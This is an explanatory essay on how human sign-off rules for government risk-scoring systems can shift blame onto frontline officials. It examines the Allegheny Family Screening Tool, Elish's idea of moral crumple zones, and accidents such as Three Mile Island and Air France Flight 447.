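# Moral crumple zones: frontline officials and the blame for algorithmic decisions

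## Frontline officials, risk scores and human sign-off

Public agencies in many countries use computer systems to help decide which families to investigate for child abuse, who receives a benefit and whose claim to check for fraud. Some systems apply fixed rules. Others produce a risk score, a number computed from past records that estimates how likely an outcome is for a person or family. Agencies often have an employee approve or change the result before it takes effect. This step is the sign-off. A human-review rule is a law or policy that requires a person to make, approve or be able to change such a decision.

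Rules requiring human oversight are common. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents that prescribe or recommend some form of it, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada's federal government requires a person to make the final decision when an agency uses a high-risk system. Critics say sign-off turns the employee into a moral crumple zone, Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how much power these employees had before the systems were introduced, and on who else shapes each decision.

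### Officials who make policy

Frontline officials are public employees who apply policy to individual cases, such as caseworkers, benefits officers and child-abuse hotline screeners. The standard account of their work is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky grouped welfare workers with teachers, police officers and judges because they all deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning the authority to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. He argued that their choices together become the policy citizens experience, whatever the legislature intended.

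In 1968 Boston's housing authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects, adopted a rule meant to remove staff choice. Applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees disliked the rule. They told favored applicants how to qualify as emergencies, acted on some files while others were lost, and used the rule's exceptions freely. Project managers failed to report vacancies, and the plan did not work.

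Staff use discretion to cope with their workload as well as to get their own way. The officials Lipsky describes have too many cases and too little time to give each person the individual attention that their training calls for. They develop shortcuts, and an agency may depend on shortcuts that its own policy forbids. More rules do not necessarily help. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that nobody could follow more than the basic ones.

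The public also wants officials to treat everyone equally and to make allowance for special circumstances, two demands that conflict. Officials at the Dutch student-grants office in the mid-twentieth century had plenty of room to make such allowances. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that these officials knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned them to ask how they were doing. The officials also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for college without help.

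### Why agencies adopt scores

Stories like these explain much of the appeal of a score, because a computer applies the same calculation to every file regardless of its surroundings. Green lists accuracy, consistency and lower costs among the reasons governments give for adopting algorithms, and cites evidence that algorithms can outperform public servants at some predictions.

Agencies also need a way to sort cases by urgency. American child-maltreatment hotlines receive more than 4 million calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and agencies cannot investigate them all. A call screener may have many government records about a family and little time to read them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool condenses hundreds of data elements for each report into one score, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*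 (2020). Repeated cases of missed abuse and concerns about money have also led agencies to adopt such tools. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) connects their spread to two decades of reforms that pushed public services to copy the efficiency of corporations.

Consistency is worth less if the calculation is wrong. Munro (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, accepts that statistical tools have beaten professional judgment in many fields, but gives reasons for caution in this field. The tools are trained on data about families who have already been reported, and low-income and minority families are overrepresented among them. Bias in past reports and decisions can pass into the score, where it is harder to see. Green adds that fixed rules cannot adapt to an unusual case. Human sign-off looks like a sensible compromise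 because it is meant to combine consistent calculation with the judgment of someone who can make an exception.

### Three ways to combine a system and an official

How much the official contributes depends on the arrangement, and agencies use three main ones.

A score can inform. The official sees it alongside the other evidence, and nothing happens until the official chooses an outcome.

A system can set a default, the outcome that takes effect unless an official changes it. An official who departs from the system's default or recommendation is said to override it. The official may have the same legal authority as before, but an override may require an explanation and a supervisor's consent, while agreeing now takes one click.

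Or the decision can be fully automated, so that no official looks at the case unless the person affected complains.

The Dutch student grants office moved through the three stages that Bovens and Zouridis call street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. At first, officers made the decisions, and computers stored information and printed the results. By the early 1980s, Bovens and Zouridis write, officers were still formally responsible for each application but in practice "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection. However, the screen-level category is broad enough to include the office after 1986, when officials no longer approved anything.

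Real systems do not always fit these categories. Allegheny County's guidelines strongly encourage staff to investigate the highest-scoring reports, so its tool falls somewhere between information and a default. An official can also treat a score as an instruction when it is meant only as information. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, can occur under any arrangement that keeps a person involved. Agreement with a score does not by itself prove automation bias, because an official may be acting reasonably in accepting a score that nothing in the file contradicts.

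Bovens and Zouridis argue that when officials lose discretion, it moves to the system's designers, who must decide what a vague legal term means before they can program it. The Dutch designers made such a choice about students' travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of the law. A misreading in the software affects every case to which the rule applies, not just the cases one officer handles.

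### False alarms and missed cases

Any method of sorting cases, human or automated, can produce false alarms, where officials act against a person or family when nothing was wrong, and missed cases, where they fail to act when something was. In child protection, call screeners "screen in" a report when they send it for investigation and "screen out" a report when they close it without one. A false alarm in this setting means screening in a harmless family, and a missed case means screening out an abused child.

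Reducing missed cases usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. A hypothetical hotline receives 1,000 reports, 50 of which involve serious abuse. Staff investigate every report above a certain score. They reach 40 of the 50 children and miss 10, and they also investigate 190 families where nothing is wrong. With a lower cutoff, they might reach 47 children and investigate 380 of the other families. Seven more children would get help, but 190 more families would be investigated needlessly. A more accurate score would produce fewer false alarms for the same number of missed cases, but somebody would still have to choose the cutoff.

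False alarms take up staff time that children in greater danger need. Investigating a low-risk family may also do it more harm than good, as *Stabilisation of the Statutory Child Protection Response*, an article on New Zealand's system, points out. In *Protecting children from abuse*, Davies (2012) describes one such investigation from the mother's side. Her one-year-old son rolled off a sofa, and a hospital scan two days later found a small skull fracture. Until a case conference 18 days later, she and her husband could be with their three children only under supervision. Police interviewed both parents under caution, and the authorities eventually closed the case. Davies thought the professionals had followed proper procedure, but she still found the experience devastating.

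Few people outside a family hear about an investigation like that, but a missed case can end in a child's death, followed by headlines and an official inquiry. After the death of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes, a six-year-old in England, the education secretary told Parliament that officials should immediately remove a child at "any inkling, any iota of harm". Community Care's *The tragic deaths of Arthur and Star* noted that no law allowed removal on that basis. Most missed cases never become visible. Munro reports that surveys of adult survivors find far more maltreatment than official services know about. The few cases that do become visible tend to be the worst, and they shape how the public judges the whole service.

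They also shape how it judges individual officials. Munro distinguishes a failure to follow a known procedure from a reasonable judgment that turns out badly, such as leaving a child with parents who seemed likely to cope. Hindsight makes the two hard to tell apart, because the warning signs look obvious once the outcome is known. Munro thinks officials respond by protecting themselves. Some remove a child "just in case", pass the family to another service, or rely too much on a risk tool because it lets them avoid responsibility for a hard decision. On this view, officials may see a score as protection from blame, which is the opposite of what critics of sign-off fear.

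### Causing, controlling, answering and being punished

People who ask who was responsible for a bad decision may be asking any of four things.

People who ask who is responsible for a wrongful refusal may want to know who caused it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) requires only that a person was one cause of the outcome, not that they were the main one. By that standard, a programmer and a caseworker can both have caused the same refusal.

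Control is a stricter test. A person controls a decision to the extent that they could in practice have made it come out differently. Porter and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge, meaning that the person could have foreseen the consequences. People can exercise control well before the moment of decision. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), counts orders, budgets and regulations as forms of control, and senior officials issue these long before a caseworker opens a file.

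Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The person with this duty often had no part in the case. In the traditional arrangement that Bovens describes, the minister or agency director answers to the outside world for everything the organization does, while junior staff answer only to their own superiors.

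Punishment is the consequence itself, which may be formal, like a fine or a disciplinary penalty, or informal, like a reputation ruined in the press. Bovens holds that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, not their use, so a director can answer to a parliamentary committee and keep their job. Conversely, some officials lose their jobs over outcomes they could not have changed.

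Bovens considers it fairest to judge each official on their own contribution, but that contribution is hard to identify. Policies pass through many committees and officials before they reach a citizen, and some of the people who shaped them have left their posts by the time anything goes wrong. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

### Who decides what

A risk score adds more hands. The division of work below is typical, although agencies differ and one person may fill two roles.

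| Role | What they usually decide |
|---|---|
| Vendor (the company or research team that builds or supplies the system) | Which records to use, what outcome to predict, how to turn legal terms into code |
| Agency head | Whether to adopt the system, for which decisions, and whether it informs, sets a default or acts alone |
| Manager | The cutoff, the number of cases per day, the procedure for an override |
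| Supervisor | Whether to approve an override, which finished cases to check |
| Frontline official | What else to look at, whether to accept or override |

An invented benefits case shows how these choices combine. Ruth is a cleaner who receives help with her rent. In March her employer changes payroll companies, so the government's records show two payments from two sources. The vendor's programmers assumed that two sources in one month mean two jobs, so the software gives Ruth a risk score of 87 out of 100 for undeclared income.

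The agency head, who has promised savings, has approved a default that suspends payment whenever a score is above the cutoff. A manager has set the cutoff at 80 and expects each benefits officer to clear forty files in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes. An officer can accept the default with one click but needs a written reason and the supervisor's approval to override it.

Imran, the officer, sees the score and a total for Ruth's income, but not the two payroll records behind it. He finds nothing that contradicts the score and accepts the suspension, and Ruth misses her rent.

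Everyone who made these choices helped cause this false alarm. The vendor could have prevented it with a different assumption, and the agency head could have required an officer to contact claimants before suspending their payments. The manager could have allowed more time. Imran had the legal power to override, but no information that gave him a reason to. When Ruth appeals, the agency has to answer to a tribunal, which restores her payments. The decision carries Imran's name, and he receives a written warning for failing to check the file, while the agency renews the vendor's contract.

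The judgment on Imran would be different if Ruth had already sent in a letter from her employer explaining the new payroll company, and Imran had read it but accepted the suspension anyway because the score was so high. That would be automation bias. The vendor's assumption would be just as wrong and the manager's target just as tight, but Imran would have had both the authority to stop the error and the evidence to recognize it.

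## How the Allegheny County screening tool enters a decision

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the people in Imran's position are the screeners who handle calls to the child-welfare hotline and the supervisors who approve their recommendations. The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. Since August 2016 its screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20.

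### Origins and versions

The county's Department of Human Services invited proposals in 2014. From the 15 it received, it chose one from a team of academics led by Rhema Vaithianathan, a health economist at Auckland University of Technology. The first version of the tool cost about $1.19 million, according to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Of this, $500,000 went to the university for the model and $280,000 to the consulting firm Deloitte for technology. The rest paid for two outside evaluations.

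Version 1 made two predictions about each child: the chance of removal from home within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of a new report within two years if it did not. Staff saw whichever score was higher. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, note that a child in a custody dispute could score high on the second prediction because people kept calling about the same issue. Screeners also saw less reason to investigate calls that this prediction ranked highly.

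The Allegheny County Department of Human Services introduced version 2 of the tool, which predicts only removal, in December 2018. The developers dropped records of public benefits and most behavioral-health records because the county's newer data no longer matched the data behind the original model. They added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the allegation itself. The county had adjusted the model again by July 2021, and by 2023 it was using version 3, which includes mental-health diagnoses.

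In January 2023 the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023) carried a report that the U.S. Justice Department was interested in the tool, which could have legal consequences. The county kept using the tool, and its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the score as part of screening but doesn't name a version.

### From a call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The tool's score can influence only these decisions. Such reports made up about 82 percent of reports after the tool's introduction, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

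When a report comes in, the screener confirms the details with the caller, checks the names against official records and adds any missing household members. The program looks these people up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation and other public services. Staff then generate the score with one click, which they must do before they decide. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. In April 2017 about one report in ten got no score, because the county held too little information about the people in it.

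The developers built version 2 from reports made between 2010 and 2014. They used 45,801 records, each covering one child in one report that the county had investigated, and checked whether the child had entered court-ordered care within two years. A statistical method called LASSO, which discards variables that add little, kept 126 of 451 variables and gave each a weight. For a new child, the model multiplies each variable (x) by its weight (b), adds the results to a constant (b₀) and converts the total into a probability of removal:

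p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₂₆x₁₂₆))

Screeners do not see this probability. The developers ranked the children in their data by p and cut the list into twenty equal groups, so a score of 20 means that a child's probability would have been in the top 5 percent of that list. *The Devil is in the Details*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that courts remove fewer than half of the children who get this score, so a 20 does not mean that removal is almost certain. The ACLU audited the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit whose *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) links to its publications on the audit.

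The developers' main measure of accuracy also concerns ranking. Given a random child who entered care and a random child who did not, Version 2 scores the first higher about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The tool scores every child in the household, including any whom the caller did not mention as a victim. The family gets the highest of these scores.

### Who decides

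The screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the decision. For most reports, the screener sees the score on a colored bar that runs from green to red, and the county makes no recommendation. For the highest and lowest scores, county rules called protocols replace the number with a label and set a default. The rules below are as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described them in April 2024, and the low-risk rule was narrower five years earlier.

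| Protocol | Rule in 2019 | Rule in 2024 | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Score of 18 to 20, at least one child under 16 | Same | Screen in |
| Low-risk | Score of 1 to 10, all children 12 or older | Score of 1 to 12, all children 7 or older | Screen out |
| None | All other scored reports | All other scored reports | None |

By the developers' 2019 estimate, the high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of reports and the low-risk protocol only 4 percent.

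Supervisors may override either default, and the department wrote in 2024 that they "do so regularly". Under the early low-risk rule, it was easier to add an investigation than to prevent one. A supervisor who closes a high-risk report must justify it in writing, but staff could investigate a low-risk report without a supervisor's explicit approval, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023). The paper discloses that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool.

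The county has not always described the supervisor's power clearly. On an earlier version of its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it said that allegations with the highest scores "must be investigated". But in its answers to frequently asked questions, it put "mandatory" in quotation marks and explained that supervisors could decide otherwise.

If the supervisor screens a report in, a different caseworker has up to 60 days to investigate, which includes visiting the home and talking to people such as teachers and relatives. This investigator and their own supervisor decide whether to open a case. The investigator never sees the score. In 2019 the department considered sharing it with the managers and supervisors of investigations, but in 2024 the department still reported that no investigator or caseworker sees it.

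This separation limits what a wrong score can do. It can lead to an investigation, but the investigator has to find independent evidence of a problem, and only a court can order a removal. Erin Dalton, the department's director, made a similar point to the Associated Press for *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), saying that court cases involve a judge and lawyers on both sides. Brian Chor, a child-welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, replied that screening is still the most important point in the process, because a family that has contact with an investigator is more likely to lose a child. Even an investigation that finds nothing can be very hard on a family, as Davies's account shows.

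Families and their lawyers cannot see the score either. One defense lawyer, Robin Frank, recalled a judge demanding a family's score and the county resisting, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Dalton worries that parents who knew their scores might avoid services they need. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former contractor for the agency, told the Associated Press that she could see a report and the screening decision, but never the tool. Anyone in her position could see what the staff decided, but not how much the score had influenced them.

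### Two calls

The audit uses a hypothetical family to show how the high-risk protocol works. Someone reports the neglect of a five-year-old who lives with two other children, aged 10 and 15. The tool gives the five-year-old a score of 5, the ten-year-old a 10 and the fifteen-year-old an 18. The family's score is the highest of these, 18, and all the children are under 16, so the default is to investigate. The screener sees a high-risk label for the whole household, which does not show that the high score belongs to the fifteen-year-old, who was not the subject of the report.

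If the county displayed only the score of the child in the allegation, the screener would see a 5. The low-risk protocol would not apply, because the child is under 7, and staff would decide without a default.

Counting the fifteen-year-old can be defended, because county staff had to assess every child in a report before the tool existed, and a teenager with a long history of contact with child services may be in real danger. The department has acknowledged that many high-risk reports involve older children and allegations that do not feel like abuse or neglect to screeners, but it says hospital records show that these children have a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. It has also suggested that many of them need a kind of help that child protection does not offer. The supervisor must still either investigate or close the report, and neither may suit the fifteen-year-old.

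Suppose a school reports a 13-year-old girl for missing classes. She scores 12, and her 8-year-old brother scores 6. Under the 2024 rules, the low-risk protocol applies and the default is to close the report. Under the 2019 rules, there would have been no default, because the family's score was above 10 and the brother was younger than 12, so the staff would have seen a score of 12 and decided for themselves.

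If the brother later came to serious harm, it would look like a mistake by the supervisor, who had the power to order an investigation. But an inquiry into the supervisor's decision alone would miss the role of the county's leaders, who had chosen to extend the low-risk protocol to families like this one.

### Removal and harm

The department's current web page says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The department's April 2024 report described the estimate more exactly, as the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The earlier web page also said that a higher score meant a greater chance of placement outside the home.

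Harm and removal often go together, but removal is an action by public officials that depends on what investigators notice, what they bring to court and how a judge rules. The developers chose removal as the outcome to predict partly because nobody has a reliable record of all maltreatment. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that there are "valid concerns" that such a model may predict how the system will respond rather than the underlying danger to the child.

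One of the department's two answers to this concern was that judges order removals after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency. This is only partly convincing, because the agency's investigation usually brings the family to the judge's attention. According to the audit, the tool also influences which families the agency investigates, and therefore which removals appear in the data used to measure the tool's accuracy.

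The stronger answer comes from records at Pittsburgh's main children's hospital, which the developers linked to the county's reports. After a high-risk report, a child's odds of hospital treatment for an abusive injury were 1.46 times those of other children, and the odds for any injury were 1.73 times as high. The score therefore gives staff some information about harm, even though the model was not trained to predict hospital injuries. The developers also tested cancer, which should be unrelated to maltreatment. They found no clear link across all children, but among non-Black children the odds were 1.68 times as high, and the margin of error excluded equal odds. This result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the tool identifies only the risk of abuse-related injuries.

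If a supervisor closes a report with a score of 19 and the child is later hurt, the wording of the current web page might lead a reader to blame the supervisor for ignoring a prediction of harm. The score actually indicates a high ranking for the chance of removal, and fewer than half of children with even the top score are removed.

### Choices made above the screener

The audit mainly argues that the developers and the county made policy when they made technical choices, such as choosing removal as the outcome to predict. The original development report described one threshold for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary", and the audit argues that such a threshold could determine whether a family's mental-health history affects its chance of being investigated.

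According to the audit, some variables count against a family if a person has *ever* been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A jail booking counts whatever the charge, even without a conviction. Parents cannot change these variables, however long ago the events took place. A behavioral-health record can also raise a score. The auditors found that, among people who matched on every other variable, scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had such a record. Three points would turn a 15, which carries no default, into an 18.

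To see what these records contributed, the auditors retrained the model without them. With all the variables, the model ranked a random pair of children correctly 73.9 percent of the time. The figure fell to 73.7 percent when they removed either the juvenile-probation records or the "ever" variables. Removing both groups and the behavioral-health data lowered it by less than one percentage point.

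The department had defended the first version by saying that every factor in it had significant predictive power and that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families. The auditors' result does not contradict the first claim. A jail record may predict removal quite well on its own and yet add almost nothing to a model that already has a hundred related facts about the family. If so, accuracy gives little reason to include it, and somebody has to decide whether it is fair to count a parent's old jail booking.

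Using one score per household affects the results more. When the auditors applied the high-risk protocol to the data, it covered 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households. Black households had higher average scores even when the auditors compared households with the same number of children. The developers had mostly reported the model's accuracy for individual children, although screeners see only a result for the family. The tool performed worse on some measures when the auditors tested it the way the county uses it.

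The county also chose the cutoffs. It set the original threshold for a "mandatory" investigation to catch as many children at risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries as possible. That aim is defensible, but it means more false alarms, and the screener has no say in the threshold. In 2019 the county reported that the defaults had done little to increase agreement with the model, and said it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores.

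The auditors asked the county for comment on January 23 and February 22, 2023, and had received none when they published. They worked mainly with the 2021 model, so their figures may not hold for version 3, although they believed it kept several of the same design choices. The county has answered other critics, usually by saying that staff can always override the tool. Dalton told the Associated Press that the score gives workers a check on their own biases. She dismissed an analysis of what the tool would do without workers as "hypothetical".

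The reply is fair for a single family, since a supervisor who thinks the score is wrong can close the report. But a supervisor cannot remove jail records from the model or separate the teenager's score from the five-year-old's, so the same problem will come up with the next family. Screeners also do not see the exact values behind a score, which makes it harder for them to know when to object.

Screening staff have had some influence over the tool's design, but the developers and the county's leaders made the decisions. Bruce Noel, who oversees the screeners, told the Associated Press that his team did not have much input into the tool's development. However, the developers added the allegation to version 2 because screeners asked for it, and the screeners' doubts helped persuade them to drop the prediction of new reports.

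### The ethical review

Before the launch, the county commissioned a review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. It published the review in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). The county calls the review independent. Dare's university also employed a member of the design team, and Dare had already written an ethical review of predictive models for New Zealand's government.

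Dare and Gambrill concluded that the tool was "ethically appropriate", subject to their recommendations. Their central argument is that if a model makes fewer errors than human screeners, refusing to use it also needs an ethical defense. Screeners were already making mistakes. The county's research found that they had screened out about one in four of the highest-risk reports and screened in almost half of the lowest-risk ones.

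On consent, they thought it important that the tool runs only after someone has called the hotline. An earlier idea had been to score every child at birth, when there would be no particular reason to look into a family's records. They also assumed that a diligent screener could already have looked up the same information, but they still wanted rules on the use of data about relatives who were not the subject of the call. The department responded that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, because screeners already had access to the data.

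Dare and Gambrill knew that the county's data might reflect racial bias. They compared the tool with predictive policing, where past searches of young Black men can lead to more such searches. They thought the child-welfare case was different, because a high score leads to a home visit that can correct the score and offer help. This is the weakest part of their argument, because it relies on families experiencing an investigation as help, and many may experience it as a threat. Their comparison with existing practice also has a gap, because the "most accurate" model is the most accurate at predicting what courts and agencies will do.

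Their approval came with conditions. The county should train staff to expect errors, restrict access to the scores and monitor the tool continuously. It should also offer families services that work, and not use the tool as a reason to cut child-protection staff or funding. The county provided three hours of training before the launch and hired outside evaluators. It also adopted a policy that the score was only additional information and should never override a worker's clinical judgment. The high-risk protocol gives the score more weight than that, because a supervisor who disagrees with it has to explain why in writing.

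Dare and Gambrill also listed ways to make the model's inevitable errors less serious. The first was to let experienced professionals use their own judgment about families the tool identifies as high-risk. Their ethical case for the tool therefore depends in part on staff being able to recognize a bad score and willing to reject it.

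## The argument that sign-off makes frontline staff absorb the blame

Even experienced staff sometimes approve a bad score, and critics of sign-off argue that they then take the blame for choices other people made. The argument began with accidents in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where operators have worked alongside automatic controls for decades.

The argument takes its name from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash so that less of the force reaches the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame when something goes wrong. Automation spreads control among designers, managers and software, but responsibility stays with whoever was at the controls. Elish writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

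### Two accidents

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. A backup supply failed because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and turned off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

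Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The presidential commission that investigated it found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the coverage paid too little attention to the control room's designers and the plant's managers. The managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting down the reactor, and workers' instructions for testing valves cut corners to save time and money.

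Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and the flight computer stopped preventing maneuvers that could stall the plane. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. To recover, the crew needed to push the nose down, but the stall warning made that seem like the wrong thing to do. The warning stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose and the readings became valid again. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

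The official investigation found several causes, including poor training and the way the aircraft's systems gave feedback to the crew, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish argues that aviation rules also put the blame on the pilot. U.S. regulations make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the plane still crashes, the failure counts as the pilot's under these rules.

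The Paris Court of Appeal has since reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On May 21, 2026, it convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, overturning their 2023 acquittal. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for it. The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them", although the court did not rule out that they had made errors. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000.

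Both companies had blamed pilot error, and both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Airbus, in *AF447 Flight* (2026), pointed out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019. The verdict shows that the first account of who was to blame can change, although here that took 17 years and the pilots had died in the crash. Even if it stands, the verdict doesn't refute Elish, who was writing mainly about public opinion in the United States.

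### An accident that operators were not blamed for

Elish does not think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine could release radiation while displaying an error that indicated it had not, so the technician would give the dose again. As at Three Mile Island, the operator was closest to the harm. But the lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline attributed the overdoses to a "computer mistake".

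Elish explains the difference partly by timing. The other two accidents made the news immediately, and reporters needed an explanation before investigators had one. The Therac-25 accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose. By then, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The operators also differed in how much they could know. The Therac-25 technicians had no way to know anything was wrong apart from patients' complaints of pain. At Three Mile Island the operators knew there was a malfunction, and the Air France pilots had enough information to recover from the stall. In hindsight, people could easily imagine these operators and pilots doing the right thing, even though poor instruments and training made that much harder than it looked.

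Finally, the Therac-25's software gave patients the wrong dose, which its designers never intended. Elish argues that the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 worked as designed after a mechanical fault, and that the design itself was the problem. A design that confuses its operators is harder to recognize as a defect than a software error like the Therac-25's.

Three accidents are little evidence for general conditions, and because the Therac-25 differed from the others in all these ways at once, they cannot show which difference mattered most. The conditions still suggest where to look in public agencies. If a supervisor closes a report with a low score and the child dies, the news is sudden, the supervisor could have ordered an investigation, and the software may have calculated the score as intended. A benefits system that wrongly stops thousands of payments is more like the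 Therac-25, because the errors may emerge slowly through complaints and appeals. If Elish is right, child-protection staff should be at greater risk of unfair blame than benefits officers.

Risk scores also make it easy to say that a system performed as designed. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, imagine a skin-cancer model with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. Its developers can respond to any particular mistake by saying that they expected some. The developers of a child-welfare score can say the same when a child with a low score is later hurt, and they may be right, since one such case doesn't prove that a model is faulty. The supervisor who closed the report has no similar defense, because nobody publishes an expected error rate for supervisors.

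### More than a scapegoat

A scapegoat is someone whom others choose to blame, and a fair investigation can clear them. Elish says a moral crumple zone is more than this because the structure of the system directs the blame. Before the flight took off, for example, the autopilot standard had already settled what would count as a malfunction. An honest investigator who relied on that standard would find that the pilot had failed rather than the autopilot, even if nobody lied about the pilot or disliked them.

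Blaming the operator also leaves the technology unchanged. If pilot error explains a crash, there is less pressure to fix a confusing warning. If the agency in the invented benefits case thinks Imran's carelessness explains Ruth's missed rent, it has no reason to correct the software's assumption that two payroll sources mean two jobs. The next claimant whose employer changes payroll companies will also get a high score.

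Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer, but she objects to a double standard. Manufacturers and regulators treat automation as safer than the person until something goes wrong, and then they expect the person to take over. In a 1986 newspaper article about a new Airbus, an expert said its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". People are bad at stepping in when automation fails. Pilots pay less attention when automation does more of the flying, and their skills fade from lack of practice.

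Car companies have given drivers a similar role. In 2015, Tesla proposed requiring drivers to "sign off" on automatic lane changes by using the turn signal. Like Imran's click to accept a suspension, this would take almost no effort and leave the responsibility with the person.

### Praise for the algorithm, blame for the official

Green applies Elish's idea to government. When a policy requires an official to approve each result, the official appears to be the one deciding, even though leaders and vendors shaped the system. Green argues that agencies and vendors can then "have it both ways", promoting the algorithm as better than human judgment while answering criticism by saying that a human checks it. Leaders can take credit for adopting the system if it works well, and punish the official who used it if it fails.

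Allegheny County's human services department has made the second kind of claim about its screening tool. In a document that Green quotes, it said the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. If there is an adverse effect, a reader who believes this will naturally suspect that a worker did not use enough discretion.

Green cites Austria's public employment service as an agency that argued both ways. It developed a system that sorted job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes one group with high chances of finding a job within six months, another with a poor outlook for the next two years, and a third in between. Each group received different support. Green reports that the agency praised the system's objectivity and precision, but called it only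 a "second opinion" when the public became concerned.

The advisers' authority to override the system later became the agency's legal defense, and it also made the advisers responsible for the system's results. Austria's data protection authority banned the system in 2020. On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled the system lawful because advisers had full authority over the decision and could override it, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* quotes the court as saying that the assessment is carried out with the advisers' active involvement and "is their responsibility".

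The authority had warned that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court thought the agency had done enough to prevent this. The agency had trained its advisers, told them to correct the result when they disagreed, and monitored whether they were routinely accepting results. Advisers also interviewed every job seeker and could see an explanation of each classification. At least on paper, they were in a much better position than Imran. By the time the court ruled, the agency had already deleted the system's data and ended the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

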